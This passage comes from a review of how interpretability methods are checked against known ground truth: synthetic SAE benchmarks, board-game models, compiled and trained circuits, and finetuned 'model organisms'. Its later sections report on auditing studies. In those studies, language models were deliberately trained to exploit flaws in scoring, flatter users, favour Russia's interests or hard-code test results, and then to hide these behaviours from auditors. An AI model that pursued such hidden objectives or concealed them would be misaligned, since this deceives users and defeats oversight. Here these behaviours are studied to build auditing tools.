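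The step-by-step calculation from the 100-dimensional test supports this. With 4,096 random directions, 25 steps would remove about a fifth of an activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions and about three quarters in 256. A design that searches this thoroughly can therefore improve its reconstruction as the features become harder to tell apart.

The researchers also varied other parts of the generator:

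| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stronger correlations | Explained variance mostly rises and F1 falls slightly, with mixed results for MCC |
| More complex patterns of correlation | Almost none |
| Lower firing rates | Broadly the same ranking |
| Deeper hierarchy | Same general ranking |
| More variable feature strengths | MCC rises and F1 falls |

They describe the overall pattern as stable, with Matryoshka best at recovery and Matching Pursuit best at reconstruction. But when feature strengths varied widely, the standard L1 design had the highest MCC, and they don't know why. This exception could matter for language models, because nobody knows how much the strengths of their true features vary.

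### Why Matryoshka wins one test and fails the other

Matryoshka leads in one study and is among the failures in the other. The studies differ in many ways:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | 16,384 in 768 dimensions |
| Average cosine with the closest other feature | About 0.36 | About 0.15 |
| Active features per dimension | 0.20 | 0.04 |
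| Latents per true feature | 1 | 0.25 |
| Firing rates | All 0.625%, or from 0.0003% to 6% | From 0.05% to 40% |
| Relations between features | None | Correlation, hierarchy and exclusion |
| Recovery scores | Closest latent for each feature | MCC and F1 |

The hierarchy is an obvious suspect. Matryoshka's nested portions encourage it to learn general features first, and independent features give it nothing general to learn. But Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last there too. They report the average cosine similarity between true and learned features for two values of k:

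| Design | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The two teams therefore rank Matryoshka differently on the same benchmark, so differences between their generators can't be the whole explanation.

Training may partly explain Matryoshka's poor result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that at low L0, many latents in Matryoshka SAEs almost never fired. Adding a loss that trains the inactive latents in each nested portion separately reduced the problem and improved the scores. Korznikov and colleagues don't mention using such a loss. However, the loss helped most at low L0, so leaving it out may not explain why Matryoshka also came last at k = 100.

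The SAEs may also have had different sizes. Korznikov and colleagues say only that they kept their earlier hyperparameters, which would mean 3,200 latents. But SAEs that small could hardly average 0.83 over all 16,384 features. Even with 4,096 latents, each would have to match four features, and a latent equally close to four perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.5 with each. So the SAEs were larger or the average covers something other than all the features. Either way, the scores aren't comparable with those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

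Neither team changed crowding, SAE size, firing rates, training and scoring one at a time when comparing Matryoshka and TopK. Until someone does, the cause of the reversal will remain unknown, and neither ranking will be a good reason to choose a design for a real model.

### A test in which no SAE recovered the features

A smaller study shows how much results can vary even with the standard design. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions and made a chosen share of them fire only when a parent feature fired. In 200 training runs, the SAEs neither recovered the features nor merged parents with children, the two outcomes earlier results had suggested. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but the median feature's best cosine similarity averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings. Even at the best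 setting, only 3.6% of features had their own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95.

Training for twice as long changed almost nothing. With a faster training method, Plascencia covered all 165 combinations of settings in another 3,300 runs, and again no SAE recovered the whole dictionary or merged a pair. The share of parent–child pairs made little difference. In the one direct comparison, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

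This seems to contradict the four-feature experiment in which Chanin and colleagues saw perfect recovery with independent features and absorption with nested ones. Plascencia suggests three possible reasons: more active features and more crowding among them; a basic L1 design without the usual remedies for inactive latents; and a strict definition of success.

The codes were also never sparse, which may help explain the poor recovery. In one typical setting, about six features were active on an average input, but the SAE used about 77 latents. This was more than the number of dimensions in the space, so the SAE could rebuild the activations without using the true directions. The sparsity penalty may have been too weak to prevent this, although the strongest penalty tested made the codes denser and the learned directions worse. Plascencia didn't test stronger penalties, other SAE designs or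 a second set of feature directions. The experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly while recovering almost none of the true directions, but it doesn't show how common this is.

### Does failure on synthetic data predict failure on real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a "lower-bound test". They argue that designs that fail on it "have little hope on real LLMs", because its features are guaranteed to be linear directions, as SAEs assume. Korznikov and colleagues similarly expect that "a more realistic setting would only increase the difficulty", because three of their four designs fail even when features are independent.

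This argument holds only if the synthetic case is no harder than the real one in any respect that affects an SAE. Linear, independent features make a test easier, but other design choices, most clearly crowding, can make it harder.

Random directions overlap less as the number of dimensions grows, and adding features increases the overlap only slowly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion features in 6,000 dimensions would have an average closest-neighbour cosine below 0.1. Their benchmark has a value of 0.15, which they acknowledge is substantially more overlap than trillions of features would have in a modern language model. They chose this level to resemble a billion features in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

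The test by Korznikov and colleagues is far more crowded. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and with random feature directions it would need more than 10⁷⁰ features to reach the test's overlap of 0.36. It would need about 460 active features at once to match the test's 20 per 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained for it had L0 values between 80 and 320. These comparisons assume that a real network spreads its features randomly. A network might place related features close together, which would make them harder to separate than the averages suggest.

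Greater realism didn't always make their own test harder, either. Switching to unequal firing rates, which they describe as more realistic, cut TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43% but raised recovery for the other three designs from almost nothing to 7–9%. Common features apparently became easier to find when they stood out from the rest.

A theoretical result helps to explain when this should happen. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sparse sums of true directions and ask what an SAE with only m latents can learn. They add up the firing rates of all the features outside the m most common and call the total T(m). Their theorem guarantees recovery of feature i when

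pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the feature's firing rate and C is a constant. The theorem also assumes that the SAE's error is close to the lowest possible, its sparsity is appropriate, features sometimes occur apart, and no small group of directions nearly cancels out.

On SynthSAEBench, an SAE with 4,096 latents leaves out 12,288 features, each of which fires on at least about 0.05% of inputs. The sum of their firing probabilities, T(m), is therefore at least about 6. No single feature's probability pᵢ can exceed 1, so none can exceed T(m), and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the SAE recovers any feature. A narrow SAE could do better on a language model than on the benchmark if the firing probabilities of the model's rare features add up to much less. An SAE may also recover features without the guarantee, since Peng and colleagues recovered many more features in simulations than the theorem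 guarantees.

They also tested a consequence of the theory on two models that turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is some evidence that SAEs find something stable in real models. But agreement between SAEs doesn't show that they have found the true features, as the early synthetic tests suggested.

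The relative strength of parent and child features can also affect a test's difficulty. In the two-feature example of absorption, let the parent have strength z₁ and the child z₂. The wrong solution uses one latent for the parent's direction and another for the sum of both directions. Exact reconstruction then requires the combined latent to fire at z₂ and the parent's latent at z₁ − z₂. A latent's activation can't be negative, so this works only if the child is never stronger than the parent.

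Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than its parent. Under that assumption and several others, they prove that a sufficiently large and accurate SAE has latents that fire on the right inputs for both common parents and their children. In the first absorption experiment, parent and child always had the same strength. This allowed a wrong solution that still scored perfectly, and nobody knows how often real features allow one.

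Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no measurements to match for some settings, and they admit that there may also be "unknown unknowns" that no one has thought to model. Korznikov and colleagues say that how to add realistic correlations without arbitrary assumptions remains an open question. These gaps leave the lower-bound argument without support for its main premise, that a synthetic test is easier than a real model in every relevant way. Nobody can establish that without knowing the relevant properties of the real model.

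Korznikov and colleagues apply the argument inconsistently. TopK's advantage disappeared when they compared SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma 2 2B, and they concluded that its success on the synthetic test was an artifact of the test's simplified design. An SAE's failure on such a test could also be an artifact of that design.

The synthetic failures still refute the more general claim that a sparse dictionary with good reconstruction must have found the true features, since even an unrealistic counterexample is enough to refute it. TopK succeeded on the equal-rate data, so the task was possible, and the data alone can't explain why the other three designs failed.

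Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE designs and training, because SAEs struggle even when features are linear. Other researchers explain the poor performance of SAEs on language models by saying that real features may not be linear directions. The results show that nonlinear features aren't needed to explain the failures, but they don't rule out that language models have some nonlinear features or that these cause additional trouble.

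### Features that are not single directions

A feature such as the time of year might need more than one direction. December is close to January, so a network could represent dates as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The generators described so far can't produce a circular feature, because each of their features is one fixed direction whose strength varies.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, replace each direction with a subspace:

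h = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + S₃f₃ + …

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and the columns of the matrix Sᵢ are the directions those numbers scale. A feature manifold is the shape that the possible values of fᵢ form, such as a circle. An SAE can approximate a circle by placing latents around it, which the researchers call tiling. They warn that this may leave fewer latents for rarer features.

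Suppose a circle has radius 1 and the SAE uses one latent at a time to represent a point on it. With eight evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is about 0.050. With 16, it is about 0.013. If the circular feature occurs on 10% of inputs, the eight extra latents reduce the overall error by about 0.0037, or 0.00046 each. A latent for a separate linear feature of strength 1 reduces the overall error by about the fraction of inputs on which that feature fires. The SAE would therefore reduce its error more by adding these latents to the circle than by using them for linear features that fire on fewer than about one input in 2,200.

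This could make a large dictionary misleading. Sixteen latents for sixteen parts of the year might each look like a clear, separate feature, while the SAE misses rare features that it had enough latents to learn. On a generator with only linear features, the same SAE might use those latents for the rare features instead, so a good score there wouldn't apply to data that also has features like the time of year.

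*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests SAEs on eight types of planted shape, including spheres, doughnut-shaped surfaces and Möbius strips. The generator embeds each shape in a larger space and adds a few together to make each activation. Different shapes shared latents when the SAE could use only a few latents at once, but when it could use many, it split individual shapes among too many of them. Scale also matters, because shapes with large coordinates would take up most of the SAE's capacity, while a small circle would look like noise.

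These data also need different scores, because MCC compares each latent with one true direction, and no direction on a circle is more correct than another. The manifold benchmark instead measures whether groups of latents capture the subspace or the shape. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add manifolds to SynthSAEBench but expect that evaluating SAEs on them will be difficult.

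## Trained networks whose contents are known in advance

A generator produces activations without a network, so no later computation depends on the planted features. Evaluators who want a network that learned its own weights, but who also want an answer key, have tried three designs:

| Network | What the evaluator knows | How the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Othello models | The position on the board after every move | Ordinary training on records of games |
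| Small transformers with a specified circuit | Which components should carry out the task | Training that rewards the network for following a given program |
| Language models with a planted behaviour | The behaviour and the data that taught it | Ordinary training, then extra training on the behaviour |

### Board games as a source of features

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and other language models, can be trained on the moves of a game and learns to predict the next move as it would the next word. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested SAEs on two such models, each with eight layers and 512 activations per token. The Othello model learned from 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, and the chess model from 16 million games between people. The game records list moves,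 such as "Nf3" in chess, but never show the board. Even so, 99.8% of the chess model's predicted moves are legal, which would be hard to achieve without keeping track of the pieces.

Given the rules of the game, a short program can compute candidate features, such as whether there is a white knight on f3, from any list of moves. Karvonen and colleagues defined a yes-or-no property for every combination of piece and square, which gives 64 × 12 = 768 properties for chess and 64 × 2 = 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether there is a pin. They then scored SAEs in two ways.

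Coverage measures whether each property has a latent of its own:

Coverage = the average, over all properties, of the best F1 score that any single latent reaches

A latent counts as firing when its activation exceeds some fraction of its highest value. The evaluator tries ten fractions, from 0 to 0.9, and keeps the one that gives the best coverage.

Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position:

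1. On 1,000 games, find every latent that detects some property with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On 1,000 other games, predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its precise latents fires, and otherwise that it doesn't hold.
3. Calculate the F1 score of each predicted board, and average over boards.

Suppose one latent fires when White has a rook on f1 and a king on g1, and another fires when White has a rook on f1 and a king anywhere else. Both fire only when there is a rook on f1, so both have perfect precision for that property. If the first fires in 60% of the positions with a rook on f1, its F1 score and the property's coverage are both 0.75. But one of the two always fires when the rook is there, so together they reconstruct the rook perfectly.

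The best SAEs showed the same gap between the two measures:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is the kind of negative control that Shi and colleagues ask for. It shows that the SAEs' reconstruction scores depend on something the networks learned. The last row shows that a supervised linear readout can recover nearly all the information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs miss some of this information.

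The coverage score of 0.48 in chess is much stronger evidence that single latents track single properties than the score of 0.52 in Othello, because a useless latent that fired on every position would score much lower in chess. In an average Othello position, each player has discs on about 17 of the 64 squares, so such a latent would reach a coverage of about 0.4. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties hold at once, so it would score no more than 0.08.

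The board scores also differed between SAEs that scored the same on the usual measures. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents were equally sparse, and the game model predicted moves equally well from their reconstructions, but the larger SAEs did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the scores to assess a new training method that reduces the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. The method replaces each activation z in the penalty with z raised to a power p, and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. By the end, the penalty on an activation of 4 is only about 1.3 times the penalty on an activation of 1, instead of four times. This raised coverage to about the level of Gated SAEs, a design that takes more compute and calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. The Gated SAEs still did better in some cases on one of the usual measures,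 so the comparison depended on the choice of score.

### The network may use other concepts

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties researchers think of. A network can track the board without dividing it up the way a rulebook does.

People describe Othello discs as black or white, for example, and early work looked for those properties. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that this makes sense for a network that predicts Black's and White's moves alternately. The same rule for legal moves then works on every turn.

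Testing a latent against the wrong property could give a misleading score. Suppose a latent perfectly tracks whether the disc on c4 belongs to the player to move, but an evaluator scores it against "there is a black disc on c4", using positions from both players' turns. If the disc is equally often black and white, the latent is right only half the time it fires, and it fires on only half the positions with a black disc there. Its F1 score is 0.5, although it matches the network's feature exactly. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's moves, when a disc's colour determines whether it belongs to the player to move. They could do this because earlier researchers had found how the network represents discs.

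The list of properties can also be incomplete. The Othello network represents which discs the last move flipped, which is not part of the current position. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) therefore describes checks against flipped discs and newly played squares as well as the board state. An SAE with latents for flipped discs would get no credit for them in an evaluation based on the board alone.

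Researchers could control the Othello network's predicted moves by adding vectors to its activations, which is good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. But the basic units of that representation may not be single squares. The network might represent common groups of pieces, and an SAE that recovered those groups would have low coverage even though it had found the network's actual features. Similarly, the rules of chess define each property on the list exactly but don't determine which properties the network treats as features. The score of 0.48 in chess could therefore reflect a fault in the SAEs, a mismatch between the network's features and the list, or both.

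### Compiling a program into a transformer

Evaluators can know how a network works by writing its weights themselves. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. RASP's operations correspond to the two main kinds of component in a transformer: attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately.

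Take a program that reports, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It needs two operations:

1. Mark each token with 1 if it is an x and with 0 otherwise. This involves one position at a time, so the compiler assigns it to an MLP.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point. This combines several positions, so the compiler assigns it to an attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far.

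For the input "x a x x", the marks are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own directions in the activations, then sets the weights so that each component reads the variables it needs and writes its result to the right place. The evaluator therefore has a complete account of the network, including its features and circuit.

The resulting networks are very different from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that compiled networks consist largely of zeros, in both weights and activations. They also have no superposition, and the task takes up only a small part of the activation space. A circuit discovery method could do well on them by ignoring components that are always zero, but that would not help in GPT-2. The compiler's developers tried to make the networks more realistic by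 compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, but the components that were entirely zero remained so. They also accept that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues keep the program but set the weights by training. They start from interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced. An interchange intervention is activation patching, where the input to the patched run is called the base and the input that supplies the new value is called the source.

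The evaluator first decides which component of the new network should do the job of each variable in the program. Training then applies matching interventions to both. In the fraction program, let the base be "x a x x" and the source "a a x x". Replacing the program's marks with those from the source changes its last output from 0.75 to 0.5. Patching the network's assigned MLP in the same way should also change its output to 0.5, and the loss penalises any difference:

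Interchange loss = the sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(P(b, s, V), N(b, s, C))

P(b, s, V) is the program's output on base input b when variable V takes the value it has on source input s. N(b, s, C) is the network's output on b when C, the component assigned to V, takes the activation it has on s. A separate loss trains the network to give the right answers without patching.

This procedure never patches components that have no job in the program, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap with a program that calculates 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The following numbers show how such a network could pass. Its output is the sum of its three nodes:

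| Run | Circuit node (3x) | Outside node A (x + 2) | Outside node B (−x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patching | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Circuit node patched from input 5 | 15 | 3 | −1 | 17 |
| Node A patched from input 5 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 9 |

The first two outputs are correct, since 3 × 1 + 2 = 5 and 3 × 5 + 2 = 17, so interchange intervention training would produce no error on them. But the third run shows that node A also affects the output, even though it isn't in the supposed circuit. If a discovery method correctly included node A, the inclusion would be scored as a mistake because node A isn't in the answer key.

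Gupta and colleagues add a second penalty, which they call the strictness loss:

Strictness loss = the sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(y(b), N(b, s, U))

Here y(b) is the correct answer for the base input, and U is a component outside the circuit, so patching it should leave the answer unchanged. In the table, the third run should give 5 but gives 9, so training would push node A towards a constant value.

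A constant node outside the circuit can still contribute to the answer. If node A always outputs 2 and node B always outputs 0, patching either from another input changes nothing. The network passes every test, although the "+ 2" comes from outside the circuit.

### How secure the known circuits are

InterpBench contains 86 transformers. The circuits in 85 of them come from RASP programs, 26 of which GPT-4 wrote. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, detecting spam words and reversing words. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2 Small. Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based models and the one with the GPT-2 circuit in detail.

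Patching a single component inside the circuits usually had a large effect. Most components outside the circuits had no effect when patched, and the most influential outside component changed only 9% of outputs. In networks trained without the strictness loss, several outside components had much larger effects. Replacing activations with their averages, a method not used in training, separated inside components from outside ones just as clearly.

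In another check, setting some component outside the circuit to zero changed at least a few outputs in eight of the 16 models. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely correct, but note that many researchers distrust this kind of intervention, because zero can be a value that a component never normally takes. Zeroing a component that makes a constant contribution, as node A does, would also change the outputs.

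The other check replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages at the same time. If the circuit alone produced the answers, accuracy should have stayed high. It ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks but fell to zero on the fraction program, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the original. Most answers on that program were off by between 0.1 and 0.5, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. This doesn't prove that the circuits are wrong, because changing many components together can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. But the original training patched only one outside component at a time, and a network can pass that test if other components compensate. To discourage this, Gupta and colleagues patched random groups of outside components when they trained the 69 models they added later.

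The specified circuit in these networks is a much more reliable reference than a guess, but less reliable than the list of directions in a synthetic generator. If a method finds a component outside the specified circuit, that component may occasionally be real.

Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic these networks are by comparing them with ordinary ones trained on the same task. On the fraction task, they measured the difference between the distributions of weights, where 0 means identical. The compiled network scored 6.87 and the one trained with the strictness loss scored 0.16. They also removed the parts that a discovery method marked as unimportant, at a range of thresholds, and recorded how accuracy changed. Over five tasks, the correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for networks trained with the strictness loss and 0.57 for compiled ones. Networks without the strictness loss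 scored slightly better on both measures, at 0.12 and 0.86, but they consider those differences too small to interpret.

These comparisons show that the networks resemble ordinary networks of the same size that perform the same small task, but not that they resemble a language model.

### Which methods find the circuit

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 program-based models to compare five circuit discovery methods:

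- Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and removes those with little effect.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components off, with a penalty for every component that stays on.
- Edge-level subnetwork probing does the same with connections.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change.
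- Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients averages gradients over several intermediate points, which gives a better estimate when the response isn't a straight line.

Each method has a setting that makes it keep more or fewer connections. The score summarises performance over the whole range of settings. It is 1 if a method always ranks the circuit's connections above the others and 0.5 if its ranking is no better than chance. ACDC did best overall, though not by a clear margin over every method:

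| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that a random ACDC score is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.03 | 54% |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.10 | 56% |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. There is strong evidence that ACDC beats ordinary subnetwork probing. Its advantage over the edge-level version of subnetwork probing is statistically significant but small, since 50% would mean no advantage. The results don't establish a difference between ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

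An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found subnetwork probing about as good as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues attribute their clearer result to having ground truth and more tasks. Another possible reason is that the gradients in their networks were very small, which they found and which may have come from training the networks until every intervention gave the right answer. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching depend on gradients, while ACDC measures effects directly, so the training that makes the circuit known may have put some of the tested methods at a disadvantage. Small gradients can't fully explain the result, though, because edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did well.

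The scoring may also have hurt ordinary subnetwork probing. That method selects components, but the score measures connections, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection whenever the method kept the components at both ends. If the circuit used only some of the connections between those components, the method would be penalized for the rest, even if it chose the components perfectly. The p-value of 0.0004 shows that the scores really differ on these networks, but not why they differ.

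Each network performs only one task. In a language model, the same components serve many tasks, and a discovery method has to separate one task's circuit from the rest. The networks also have too few features to need superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them. They suggest training future networks on many circuits at once.

InterpBench argues that methods that fail on its networks won't work on the most advanced language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same lower-bound argument for synthetic activations, and both versions have the same weakness, which is that the test case could be harder than a real model in some ways. Small networks with one task are easier in most ways, but their tiny gradients may make them harder for some methods.

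### Language models with a planted behaviour

None of these networks can hold a conversation. To test interpretability on full language models, researchers train an existing one further, or finetune it, to teach it an unusual behaviour. They then ask an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour to find it. Researchers call these models "model organisms" too, but here the term means a model with a deliberately planted problem, not a standard subject that many laboratories share.

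Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it not to reveal this. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. Such a game gives only a few results because auditors can't play again once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with a language model and the single target model with 56 models. Each target is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, or flattering everybody. The researchers combined two methods of teaching each behaviour with two methods of concealing it, which produced four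 versions of each.

The researchers taught the model a behaviour by training it either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The documents reported fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and the researchers then told the finetuned model that it was PRISM-4. Many of the finetuned models described their behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected these admissions and had another model rewrite them without the revealing parts. They used two methods to train a model to conceal its behaviour. One trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The other, KTO, also trained it away from the original admissions, and concealed the behaviour better.

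The evaluator knows the behaviour and the data used to train it into the model. Tests on 50 scenarios per model confirmed that every target model shows its behaviour more often than the original Llama does. But nobody knows how the finetuned weights produce the behaviour. A preference for Russia's interests could come from a new feature, from a stronger connection to an existing one, or from small changes throughout the network. The benchmark can therefore establish that an auditor named the right behaviour, but not that an SAE latent matches the feature responsible or that a proposed circuit is correct.

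The answer key is incomplete even as a list of behaviours. Llama already had quirks before the finetuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove them. An auditor who correctly reported one of those would get no credit.

### What AuditBench measures about interpretability tools

The auditor in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and in each condition it has one extra tool. After investigating, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

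With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools needed no access to the target's activations. With these tools, another model writes many varied prompts, the target responds to all of them, and the auditor reads the responses. The success rate was 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote messages as if it were the user, and 51.6% when it continued an answer that someone else had begun.

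Tools that read or changed activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had been trained by imitation to conceal it. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations. On models trained with KTO, which produced stronger concealment, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

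Some behaviours were exceptions. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. The auditor found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone but in eight of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. With two of the prompting tools, however, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

These success rates only partly reflect the quality of the SAE latents, because a failure can come from the SAE, the choice of prompts, the filter that selects which latents to show, or the auditor. In a target that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditor had this useful clue but asked generic questions about code and missed the behaviour. The SAE tool also used activations from only 50 generic prompts, and a model that treats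 Anthropic researchers differently might not activate the relevant latents unless a prompt mentions Anthropic.

A success can also be misleading. *Pando* (2026) points out that if the target would reveal its behaviour in conversation anyway, a tool that works on activations may appear useful only because it gets the model to say more. The benchmark therefore controls whether a model's explanations of its own decisions are accurate, misleading or absent, and gives the comparison method the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were accurate, prompting alone did at least as well as every method that used the model's internals. Internal access helped only if the method could isolate the features that mattered to the decision.

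### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Finetuning on a single subject can leave an obvious mark on a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks by comparing a model's activations before and after finetuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the planted subject. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference:

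δⱼ = average of (activation at token j after finetuning − activation at token j before)

They then interpreted the difference δⱼ in two ways. They translated it into the words that the model most associates with it, and they added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. One model had been finetuned on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. Its associated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers added the difference while asking for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "cat coffee".

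The researchers applied this method to 33 finetuned models, most of which had learned false facts from invented documents. They gave the results to an auditor based on GPT-5 and allowed it five prompts to test its ideas. It identified the general subject of the finetuning in 91% of the models, and in 82% when allowed no prompts. An auditor without the activation differences identified the subject in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

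The likely cause is overfitting. If every finetuning example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the original activations along δⱼ. The models became worse at predicting the finetuning data, as expected, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

Finetuning on varied conversations, the kind of training that turns a basic language model into a chatbot, left much weaker traces, and the method found little or nothing. When the researchers compared a basic model with a chatbot that had then been finetuned on false facts, those facts still stood out, even though the difference between the models also included all the changes from the chatbot training. A behaviour that emerged gradually during varied training would probably not stand out in this way.

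Evaluators can make the traces fainter by mixing unrelated text into the training data. With equal amounts of planted and unrelated data, the auditor could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. However, the models sometimes learned the false facts less well, most noticeably in a small Llama model. In AuditBench, half of the training conversations were ordinary ones, but Sheshadri and colleagues mention no unrelated text among the training documents. Models trained on documents were easier to audit, which is consistent with the result on mixing, though the two training methods differ in many other ways.

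In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that how easily interpretability methods detect a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the model and how researchers produce the data. Large differences remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed its behaviour. Building the behaviour into a more realistic training process, instead of adding it at the end, often made it harder to detect, as did training one model to copy another that already had the behaviour.

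A high success rate on one set of planted behaviours could therefore reflect how its designers trained the models more than how good the tool is. Few studies have checked for this. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists five things researchers could measure in a finetuned model: how often it shows the behaviour, whether it keeps its knowledge, whether it still chats well, whether its written reasoning remains natural, and whether its activations do. According to that list, the hidden-objectives study by Marks and colleagues measured only the first.

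Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal the planted behaviour, whereas a habit a model picks up by accident may show in its ordinary answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps uncover planted behaviours would also help with natural ones. The evidence does support the narrower claim that a behaviour added at the end of training, with data on a single subject, is often easier to detect from activations than one taught as part of more varied training.

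## What reliance on known circuits leaves out and leaves uncertain

A planted behaviour can be easier or harder to find than one a model learned in ordinary training. Circuits that researchers have traced by hand in ordinary networks avoid this uncertainty because nobody planted them. But researchers have traced few such circuits, and they may have made mistakes.

### Which circuits serve as standards

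Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, needed known circuits to test methods that search for circuits automatically. Three came from language models:

| Task | Example | Network | Connections in the reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Anna and Tom met, Anna gave a book to" → "Tom" | GPT-2 Small | 1,041 of about 33,000 |
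| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" → any number above 17 | GPT-2 Small | 262 of about 33,000 |
| Docstring completion | The next argument name in a Python function's description | A four-layer model | 37 of 1,377 |

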